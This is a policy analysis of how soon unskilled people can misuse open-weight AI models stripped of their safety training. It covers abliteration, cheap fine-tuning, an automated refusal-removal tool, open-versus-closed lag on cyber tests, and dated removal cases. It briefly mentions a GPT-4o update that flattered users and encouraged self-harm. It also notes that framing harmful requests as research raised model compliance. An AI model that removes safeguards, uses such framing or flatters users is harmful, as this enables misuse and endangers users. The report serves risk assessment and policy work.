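# How soon unskilled people can use open-weight AI models stripped of their safety training

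## Open-weight models, safety training and the unskilled user

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies in the United States, China, France and several other countries publish such models, usually after training them to decline harmful requests. That training shapes the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so anyone with a copy can try to undo it. The result is a stripped model, which many sources call "uncensored", and people who make one often publish it.

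How soon someone with no technical skill can use a newly published, capable model to do harm depends on what limits them. The limit may be ability, because current models cannot guide a beginner through a difficult task, or it may be ease of use, because the person needs a version of an existing model that does not refuse and is simple to operate. If ability is the limit, the main policy decision is whether to publish the next, stronger model. If ease of use is the limit, much depends on the people and websites that remove models' safety training, convert the models and host them after publication.

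### What a developer gives up by publishing

A stored language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the values that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and as the result of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without paying for it. Developers often call such releases "open source", although many keep back the training data or the full code. An outsider therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but needs only the weights to run it, change it and pass it on.

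A closed model stays on servers under its developer's control, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it for what. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist use of AI. Access ranges from models that a company uses only internally, through hosted and gated ones, to unrestricted download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats the public release of the weights as the critical point, because the developer then permanently loses operational control.

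Developers of the leading closed models combine safety training, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and enforcement of usage policies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of these protections stop working once a model's weights are published. The classifiers are separate programs, and a user with a private copy of the model can leave them switched off. The developer cannot monitor use because no traffic passes through its servers, and it cannot ban users because they do not need an account.

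Developers also cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, at more than three million a month. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

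Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the weights and travel with every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. According to Casper and colleagues, however, enough fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples, can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best make them difficult to remove. Removal has not been very difficult so far. Hadley reports that people have stripped the safety training from large open-weight models within days of release.

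Much of the appeal of open models also comes from the loss of central control. Organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and researchers can examine parameters that a closed interface hides. Even Hadley, who regards stripped models as a grave danger, says he is not arguing against publishing weights.

### Knowledge, ability and willingness

Developers build a model in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), learns the patterns in them and gains most of its core knowledge. During post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, for instance by training it on good answers and rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model then refuses to explain how to make a weapon, even where its weights still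 contain the knowledge to answer.

Discussions of "dangerous models" often conflate three properties: knowledge, ability and willingness. Knowledge is the information a model can draw on. Ability is what the model can do with that information, such as finding the fault in a failed procedure or completing a long chain of steps with software tools. Willingness is shorthand for how often the model answers harmful requests instead of refusing them, and the word implies nothing about intentions or feelings.

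Willingness can change while the other two stay the same. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, framing each request in several ways. The models fulfilled 17 percent of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42 percent when it was research, although the technical content and the models' weights were the same. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in the organisation's taxonomy and allowed one question and one answer each time, so the percentages are rough, but the increase is hard to explain by anything except willingness.

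A model may also lack the ability to complete a harmful task that it does not refuse. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot released its weights. As Hadley summarises it, the model's safeguards did not stop it at all from attempting to develop software exploits. But on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Removing Kimi K3's safety training would have helped an attacker little on that task, since refusals were not what limited the model.

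Removing refusals makes a model more willing to answer but leaves its knowledge and skills roughly unchanged. A producer (the person who strips a model and publishes the result) either retrains the model on a small set of examples or edits its weights directly, which is called abliteration. Both methods expose what the model learned in pre-training, without adding facts about chemistry or skill at programming. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once it has been learned.

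Stripping is meant to change only a model's willingness to answer, but Hadley warns that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. A skilled team can go further and train a model on specialist material, which may raise its ability in a harmful field, but this is a different and more demanding job than removing refusals.

Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between an intact model and its stripped version grows with model size; small models have few dangerous capabilities for refusals to block. Developers can limit the knowledge itself by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned, although a user may still be able to supply the missing documents with the request.

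### Who counts as unskilled

An unskilled actor here means someone who can install a program or use a website but cannot alter a model and lacks expertise in the harmful task. Zhang separates these two deficits by rating technical sophistication and prior domain knowledge on independent five-step scales. A person at the first technical step types prompts into existing interfaces, and a person at the second runs models on their own machine. Direct work on the weights, including abliteration, begins only at the fourth step. The knowledge scale runs from no relevant knowledge to intuitive mastery of the field.

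A hobbyist who modifies models for fun may be able to strip a model's safety training without help, but still need the model to supply all the expertise for a harmful task. An expert criminal may be unable to modify a model, but need only marginal help from one and be able to recognise a bad answer. An unskilled person needs someone else to strip the model, relies on it for the task, and has no good way of telling a correct instruction from a confident mistake.

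Relying on other people to strip a model is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Tse and colleagues divide possible misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They observe that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group alone, because a capable team can strip a model once and re-release it for everyone else. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

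Quantization and local runners have also made the technical step that Zhang places above the basic user easier. Quantization stores each parameter at lower precision. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only about 15 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a good home computer. A local runner is a program that downloads a quantized model and opens it in something like an ordinary chat window, with little setup.

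The largest models are still too large to run at home. One with 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from frontier-scale open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who have the computing power and expertise to run and retrain them. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, since it no longer applies once someone with enough hardware offers a stripped model as a hosted service. Both are right, because size is a real barrier for someone working alone but not for a customer of such a service.

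In company documents, "novice" usually means someone better prepared than an unskilled user. Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. OpenAI's novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's policy gives undergraduate degrees in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background, and the Emirati company G42 describes a person with introductory biology experience. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" comes closest to an unskilled actor. A finding that a model helps novices, or fails to help them, may therefore not apply to a person who has not studied science since school. By Zhang's account, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although their models cannot be recalled once released.

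### Two answers to what the unskilled user is waiting for

One answer is that unskilled people will have to wait for a more capable model. Much harmful work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Zhang draws on a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley that identified it as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A model can explain a procedure perfectly to someone who still lacks the manual skill and judgement to complete it. Hadley reports a related argument from Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who wrote in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they can do, and that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. An older objection is that a search engine already finds most of what a model would say.

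If this is right, a copy of today's best open model that was stripped of its safety training and easy to use would change little. What would matter more is when open models become capable enough to make up for the user's lack of expertise. Open models trail closed ones by "only several months", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so the timing would depend largely on progress at the closed laboratories.

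The other answer is that capable models are already public, and that novices lack a version that does not refuse and is easy to run. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang, who reports those figures, also describes a 2026 trial in which novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Hadley argues from the sceptics' own premise that if terrorists prefer technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and adaptable, a stripped model on private hardware suits them very well. On this view, the delay that protects the public is the ease-of-use lag, the time between the open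 release of a capable model and the point when an unskilled person can run a version that does not refuse.

The evidence for this second view is suggestive but indirect. The test and the trial both measured knowledge, not physical work, and the novices in the trial used closed models such as OpenAI's o3. The framing result from Tech Against Terrorism also weakens this view somewhat. If claiming to do research can get 42 percent of harmful requests past models that mostly still had their safety training, a novice has less reason to wait for a stripped one. The case for ability as the limit can become outdated, because a judgement about what models cannot do for a beginner applies only to the models tested, and open developers keep publishing stronger ones.

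The two answers differ on the binding constraint, the factor whose removal would bring misuse forward the most. In one hypothetical case, no better model appears, but every novice receives a version of the best open model that never refuses and runs in an ordinary app. In another, a far more able open model appears, but its refusals hold and there is no easy way to run it. People who think the model's ability is the limit expect the first change to have little effect on misuse, while people who think ease of use is the limit expect little effect from the second.

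The constraint may well differ from one harm to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, which suggests that models have been capable enough for these purposes for some time. Its assessment of biological weapons is far less certain. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

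## The steps between an open release and an unskilled user

After a capability first appears in a closed model, several things have to happen before an unskilled person can misuse it in private. A developer releases an open-weight model with the same capability. Someone removes its refusals, and someone, often another person, converts the modified model to run on ordinary computers or makes it available through a website. The user then has to hear of it, find it and get it working. Most published measurements cover only the time until the open-weight model is released.

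### Adding up the delays

A simple sum gives the date on which a person can first use a capability:

Date of access for a person of skill *s* = open release date of a model able enough for *s* + the shortest delay among the available routes

The sum uses the delay for the fastest route because a user needs only one that works. One route is to download a stripped model. Its delay is the time people take to remove the refusals and package the result, plus the time the user takes to find and install it. Another route is a hosted service, where the operator does the technical work and the user only has to find the website. Some developers release models that barely refuse requests, which reduces the delay to the time needed for packaging or hosting.

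The remaining route is to misuse a closed service, for instance by disguising a harmful request as research. Someone who succeeds can get access before any open release, because closed models usually reach a given ability months before open ones. This route is less dependable than a private copy, since the developer can block it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found weaknesses in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to find a weakness differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

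Hardware can add another delay. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on a September 2026 study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, in which the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below it. Someone with only a home computer must wait until an operator hosts the large model or a small model catches up with it.

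### Why less skill calls for a more able model

An expert can use a model that gets most of a procedure right, because the expert can recognise its mistakes. An unskilled person can't recognise them, and so needs a model that makes few mistakes and can recover from them without help. As open models improve, they therefore become good enough for experts before they become good enough for unskilled people.

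In Hacktron's *php2shell*, a researcher at the security company gave five models the same working attack on a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and asked them to adapt it to an isolated test server. Two closed models succeeded, Claude Mythos 5.1 in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open models failed. GLM-5.3 made the attack work locally but could not complete it against the remote server in more than 20 hours, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not get through the opening stage. The researcher concludes that adapting the attack to each target takes "serious skill from either a human or an AI".

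This was one company's test on one target, but it shows how the same model can be enough for some people and useless to others. A specialist could perhaps have finished what GLM-5.3 began. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported getting much more out of the model. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who can design such an experiment already have an open model that helps them, but a beginner who needed the PHP attack would still have had to wait for a more capable one.

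Skill also shortens the wait for a usable model. Someone who can strip a model does not have to wait for a producer to do it, and someone with access to a large server does not have to wait for a small version. Experts therefore gain access earlier for two reasons, and measuring the gap between expert and novice misuse would not by itself show which reason mattered more.

### How far open models trail closed ones

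AISI published its first public measurement of the frontier-to-open lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both candidates for the most capable open model at their release. It compared each with earlier closed models to find one that performed about as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

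One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. AISI graded them by how much experience a person normally needs to do them. Eighteen were suitable for a technical non-expert, 25 for someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for a specialist with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

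The other part used simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI's main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it, and that closed model was not at the frontier. Together, the two parts put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. In AISI's unpublished tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

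AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence, because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking ability or because it can't sustain long tasks. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. The study gives no basis for predicting how long open models will take to repeat those jumps.

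Results from later in the year suggest that the cyber gap stopped shrinking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the joint evaluation mentioned earlier, found that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. But on a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 cases on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

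The gap in overall ability appears smaller. Epoch AI calculates that, on its general index of model capability, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it reported earlier. The Mozilla study estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that several flagship open models were two to six months behind when released.

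Raschka's figures also show that the lag grows each day until someone publishes a better open model, and then drops at once. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. On 3 December it still led the open models but was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed. A model's lag is therefore shortest on the day of its release.

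The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. AISI's trends report, using data up to the autumn of 2025, put it at four months on a widely used set of benchmarks and up to eight months on long tasks. AISI suggests that developers who trail the leaders may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or that open models struggle more with long tasks. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models during private tests may exaggerate the difference. On narrow tasks there may be no gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a vendor's trial in November 2026 in which two open models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted flaws in web applications.

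The results on long tasks are probably the most relevant to an unskilled user, who cannot step in when the model stalls. They favour a lag of around half a year over the shorter general figures. This is a rough estimate, and it covers only the time up to the day of the open release.

### A test for the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the wait that, if cut to zero while the other stayed the same, would bring the date of access forward more. Two examples with invented numbers show how the binding constraint can differ.

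Suppose that a closed model first shows a dangerous ability on day 0 and an open model matches it on day 120. If people then need 17 days to strip the open model of its safety training, package it and bring it to an unskilled user, that user gains access on day 137. Instant tooling would have brought access forward by 17 days, while an open model released on day 0 would have brought it forward by 120. Most of the delay is therefore the wait for a capable open model, and a policy aimed at the tooling would have at most a few weeks to take effect after that model's release.

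In the other example, an able model has already been open for a long time on day 0, but using it without refusals takes skills that most people lack. A simple service arrives on day 300. Setting the wait for an able model to zero changes nothing, because that wait is already over. If the service had existed from day 0, unskilled users would have had access 300 days earlier. Ease of use is the binding constraint in this example, so a more capable open model would help unskilled users only if it were also easier to use.

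The result of the test depends on the person as well as the task. In the case with the 17-day tooling delay, someone who could strip the model in a day would gain access on day 121, and the wait for an open model would account for almost all of the delay. The result also depends on which date counts as day 0, because a wait that has already ended cannot delay anything that happens next, even if it was the longest.

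Because the sum uses only the shortest route, closing that route delays access only until the next one becomes available. Suppose the 17 days are for a stripped download and a hosted service would take 40. Removing every stripped download would move the date from day 137 to day 160, a delay of 23 days. Closing only the hosted service would not change the date.

### Inventing a tool and applying it again

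Two kinds of delay separate a release from easy use, and they differ greatly in length. One happens once for each step, while someone works out how to do it and writes a program that lets others repeat it. The other happens with every release, until someone applies that program to the new model.

Today's tools took years to develop, but that delay was a one-off. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 work in which small teams with access to a model's weights removed its safeguards cheaply. Before an unskilled person could use a stripped model, other people still had to write editing programs that required no knowledge of training, agree on file formats for compressed models, build software to run models locally, and set up services. Each step required experiments, some of which failed or produced models that worked badly.

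Nobody has to repeat that work when a developer publishes another model of a familiar design. A producer runs an existing program on the new files, a redistributor converts the output, and a local runner that already supports the design opens it. The remaining time is mostly spent computing, uploading and waiting for somebody to take an interest. When many producers work in parallel, the user only has to wait for the fastest one. The wait after each release can therefore fall to hours, although the larger models in Hadley's account took days.

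An unfamiliar model design can restart part of the one-off wait. If a developer changes how a model arranges its parameters, the old converter may fail, the local runner may not open the file, and the editing program may change the wrong parts. Programmers then have to update each tool, but they already know the general method and should need far less time than the method's inventors did. A much larger model also causes a delay, because producers and redistributors need larger machines to run their programs on it.

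New ways of using models can also create a one-off wait. In AISI's simulated attacks, the model used software tools to carry out long sequences of actions, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. This requires a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and divides up the work. AISI reported in its trends report that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 percent, compared with the same generation of models in a minimal setup. A good scaffold that anyone can install would therefore shorten the wait for ease of use and, in practice, make the available model more capable. The test for the binding constraint is least precise in such cases because one improvement moves both dates.

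Estimates based on past delays need the same care. Averaging the long waits of the early years, when the methods were still being invented, with today's short ones gives a figure that describes neither period. The early waits are a poor guide to the next routine release, and so is a delay of hours for a familiar design when a new release breaks the existing tools.

### The adaptation buffer and where it ends

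Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes an "adaptation buffer", the period from when observers can clearly forecast that a harmful use will soon be possible to when the ability is widely available. This period is useful only if people prepare during it. Governments and companies can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying wide availability for a while.

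Toner does not believe that anyone can delay availability indefinitely. Although the best models keep getting more expensive to build, the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The ability needed to help a novice attack a power grid is also a fixed level, so preventing its spread gets harder every year. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

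*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* organises preparation around a chain of five steps: development of an ability, diffusion (when it becomes available to users), harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Measures at the early steps change which abilities exist and who can get them. Adaptation takes the spread of an ability as given and acts on the later steps. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from causing harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against fraudulent emails written with AI, a company might hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise fraud (defence), and limit what an intruder could do with stolen documents (remedy).

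Neither account specifies when the buffer ends. Toner refers to both "proliferated models" and wide availability, which could mean the open release or something later. Bernardi and colleagues say an ability diffuses when it becomes available to "various users", but different users get it on different dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in effect ends the buffer at open release. It counts the closed models' lead of about six months as time to prepare and assumes that "anybody in the world can download the weights and retrain the AI". Most people cannot do this themselves, so the assumption is true only if others quickly do it for them.

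There is still a good case for measuring the risk from the date of open release, because that date is public and no one can reverse the release. A skilled criminal does not have to wait for a convenient app, and one able attacker is enough for an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Defenders who count on poor tooling for extra time cannot know in advance how much they will get, and it may be only hours.

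The date of easy use is the better end date where harm grows with the number of people who can cause it. A bank that copes with a few skilled fraudsters may fail against thousands of unskilled ones. A repair completed between open release and easy use still protects against everyone who has yet to gain access. The sensible course is to plan the most important defences for the date of open release and to estimate separately when unskilled people will follow. The two dates deserve equal weight only where a tool still has to be invented, because otherwise they may be just days apart.

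The time before open models catch up can run out quickly. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were present, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so almost three months of that time had passed before the result was public. If AISI's figure of four to seven months for the lag also applied to this jump, which is far from certain, an open model with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027.

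Many defenders need longer than that. Hacktron notes that some systems remain vulnerable for months or years after a fix exists, because their owners cannot tolerate the interruption or depend on old software. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics within a week.

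## How quickly and cheaply refusals are removed

After a developer publishes a model, unskilled users still have to wait for somebody to remove its refusals. In 2023 this took machine-learning skills and money for computing. By 2026 a free program could do it to some models in minutes, and the main exceptions were very large or unusually designed models.

### Cost fell first, then skill

When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, users of the forum 4chan substantially modified the model within two weeks, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology. GNET presumed that they were amateur hackers. They wanted extremist chatbots, so the episode is evidence of how fast amateurs could change a model, and only indirectly of how fast they could remove refusals.

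One way to remove refusals at the time was to train a model further on conversations with every refusal deleted. This cost far less than building a model because the developer had already paid for the pre-training, but it still took an engineer and a lot of computing. 404 Media reported that Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was releasing uncensored models based on Meta's Llama, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for the computing behind one of his projects.

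By the end of October 2023, the price of removing refusals had fallen below $200, as Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) showed in *BadLlama* by retraining the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The altered model readily produced harmful content in tests and kept the original's general performance. The researchers withheld the weights, the training data and the method because others might misuse them.

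Removing safety training from much larger models soon cost no more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model by partial retraining, again for under $200. Partial retraining is cheap because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves almost all of the original parameters unchanged. In another study the paper cites, about an hour on a consumer graphics card was enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had previously refused.

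Since 2024, abliteration, the direct editing of a model's weights, has made retraining unnecessary to remove refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) traces the method to research on 13 chat models, which found that refusals depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Editing is cheap because it changes only a few parts of the model, and one graphics processor is often enough.

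According to 10a Labs, removing refusals before November 2025 still required understanding how the models work internally and using the programming language Python. For small and mid-sized models, cost therefore stopped being much of an obstacle about two years before lack of skill did.

In November 2025 producers began using an automated tool from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The tool searches for an edit that works, which an expert would otherwise do by trial and error. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's original stripped models. Producers made an average of about 89 originals a month before the tool and about 338 a month afterwards.

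The number of producers that 10a Labs had identified grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 in the four and a half months after the tool appeared. That is about 90 new producers a month, compared with fewer than 30 before. About half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of those who used retraining.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says the tool needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals used to be the job of a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. A laptop at that price only has enough memory for a small model, so his description fits small models best.

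Zhang places abliteration at the fourth step of a five-step scale of technical skill. For a model that the tool supports, the skill required is now closer to the second step, running a model on one's own machine. Someone who can only install ordinary programs may still struggle, but hobbyists no longer need to understand what they are changing.

### The Financial Times test and the developer's own figures

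In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice published a test of stripped models and the automated software that produces them. The Irish Times reprinted the newspaper's account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used this software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions on subjects the original had refused to discuss.

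The test is good evidence that removing refusals no longer requires a research laboratory. It is weaker evidence that beginners can do it, because the newspaper worked with a security company and did not say which computer it used. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory, so the newspaper may have used a compressed copy or a rented machine. Llama 3.3 had also been public for well over a year, so the test shows that the work took ten minutes but not how soon after a model's release it can be done.

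The tool's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also said that people had used the tool to create more than 3,500 models, which users had downloaded 13 million times.

The 90 minutes are plausible, since Weidmann knows the tool better than anyone and the edit itself can take far less time. The count of 3,500 models is hard to reconcile with 10a Labs' data. Producers published about 338 originals a month by all methods combined, or about 1,500 between the tool's appearance and early March 2026. Even if all of them had been made with this tool, the total would have had to more than double by May to reach 3,500. Weidmann may have included copies that other people repackaged, or models that 10a Labs' search missed.

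Sokhansanj's download figure is a poor measure of the number of users. He explains that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and that the same person may download a model again for each new computer or rented server.

### From open release to the first stripped version

Few people have put dates on how soon after a release somebody publishes a stripped version.

The best-documented recent case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, had published a version of the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with much of OpenAI's safety training undone. VentureBeat did not say his version was the first, so someone else may have been faster.

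For the largest models, usually either the release date or the date of removal is known, but not both. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the release of Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and dated its predecessor, Kimi K2, to July 2025. Hadley mentions that researchers had demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, by July 2026. SC Media (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, said a company was offering access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3 by early September 2026, but did not say when GLM-5.3 was released.

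| Model | Weights public | Earliest dated removal | Interval | Who dated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Leaked in 2023 | Modified by amateurs, apparently to make extremist chatbots | Within two weeks of the leak | GNET |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 31 October 2023, in a research paper; weights withheld | At most 105 days | Gade and colleagues, by the date of their paper |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | By July 2026, in research | At most about a year | Release: Willison; removal: Hadley |
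| gpt-oss (20b) | 5 August 2025 | August 2025 | Under two weeks | Release: OpenAI; removal: VentureBeat |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Day of release | 90 minutes | The tool's developer, in The Irish Times |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | No date found | Unknown | Release only: Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | No date found | On offer by early September 2026 | Unknown | Removal only: SC Media |

Most of the intervals in the table are upper limits, so they don't establish a steady fall from 105 days to 90 minutes. The interval for Llama 2 includes the time Gade and colleagues took to test their model and write a paper, and someone else could have stripped Llama 2 much earlier without leaving a dated record. The interval for Kimi K2 is even less precise, because a research demonstration a year after release does not rule out a stripped version in the first week.

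The recent evidence suggests that stripped versions of moderate-sized models become available between a few hours and two weeks after release. The only evidence for the largest models is Hadley's general report that people have stripped large systems within days of release, and Hadley gives no date for any of them.

### An upload is not proof of removal

A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse harmful requests, and the evidence that removal worked varies a good deal across the intervals. Gade and colleagues tested their version of Llama 2 on two established collections of harmful requests. Morris ran short tests on his version of gpt-oss and found that it gave instructions the original would refuse, but sometimes still behaved like a polite assistant when he formatted the prompt as a conversation. Weidmann's claim about Gemma 4 came without published test results.

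The large counts have the same weakness. 10a Labs had a language model sort repositories into categories and did not check the results by hand. Sokhansanj identified 8,608 repositories and tested 20 of the models. Those 20 complied with far more unsafe requests than unmodified models did, so the labels are probably right in most cases. However, neither study shows how many uploads don't work as labeled.

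Producers often check their edited models by counting stock refusal phrases in short answers. This method can miss responses that contain no stock phrase but still don't answer the question. Young compared such counts with the results of a separate automatic judge. The two agreed on average, but differed by a mean of 7 percentage points for individual models. Young also cites a practitioner's unreviewed post, in which phrase counting found three to five refusals per 100 requests while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. Young's own judge may be wrong too, since nobody has checked it against human ratings of edited models.

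Some edits fail to remove refusals. One of the methods Young tried on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model made it refuse more often. This does not disprove Weidmann's claim, because he may have used a different method, but it shows why the time of an upload cannot be treated as the time of a successful removal.

If an attempt to remove refusals fails and the model still refuses, an unskilled user loses little time. The user notices after a few questions and downloads another version.

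### What still slows removal at the largest scale

Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot published the model already compressed, and a producer cannot expect to shrink it much further without damaging it. Each H200 graphics processor that Morris used has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3's weights alone would take twelve of them.

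Some alterations cost more than the 2023 figure of under $200. Morris trained a model with 21 billion parameters for four days on eight of these processors, or 768 processor-hours, which comes to about $2,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. He was trying to return the model to the state of a plain text predictor, which is more ambitious than removing refusals, so his total is not a fair price for an ordinary removal.

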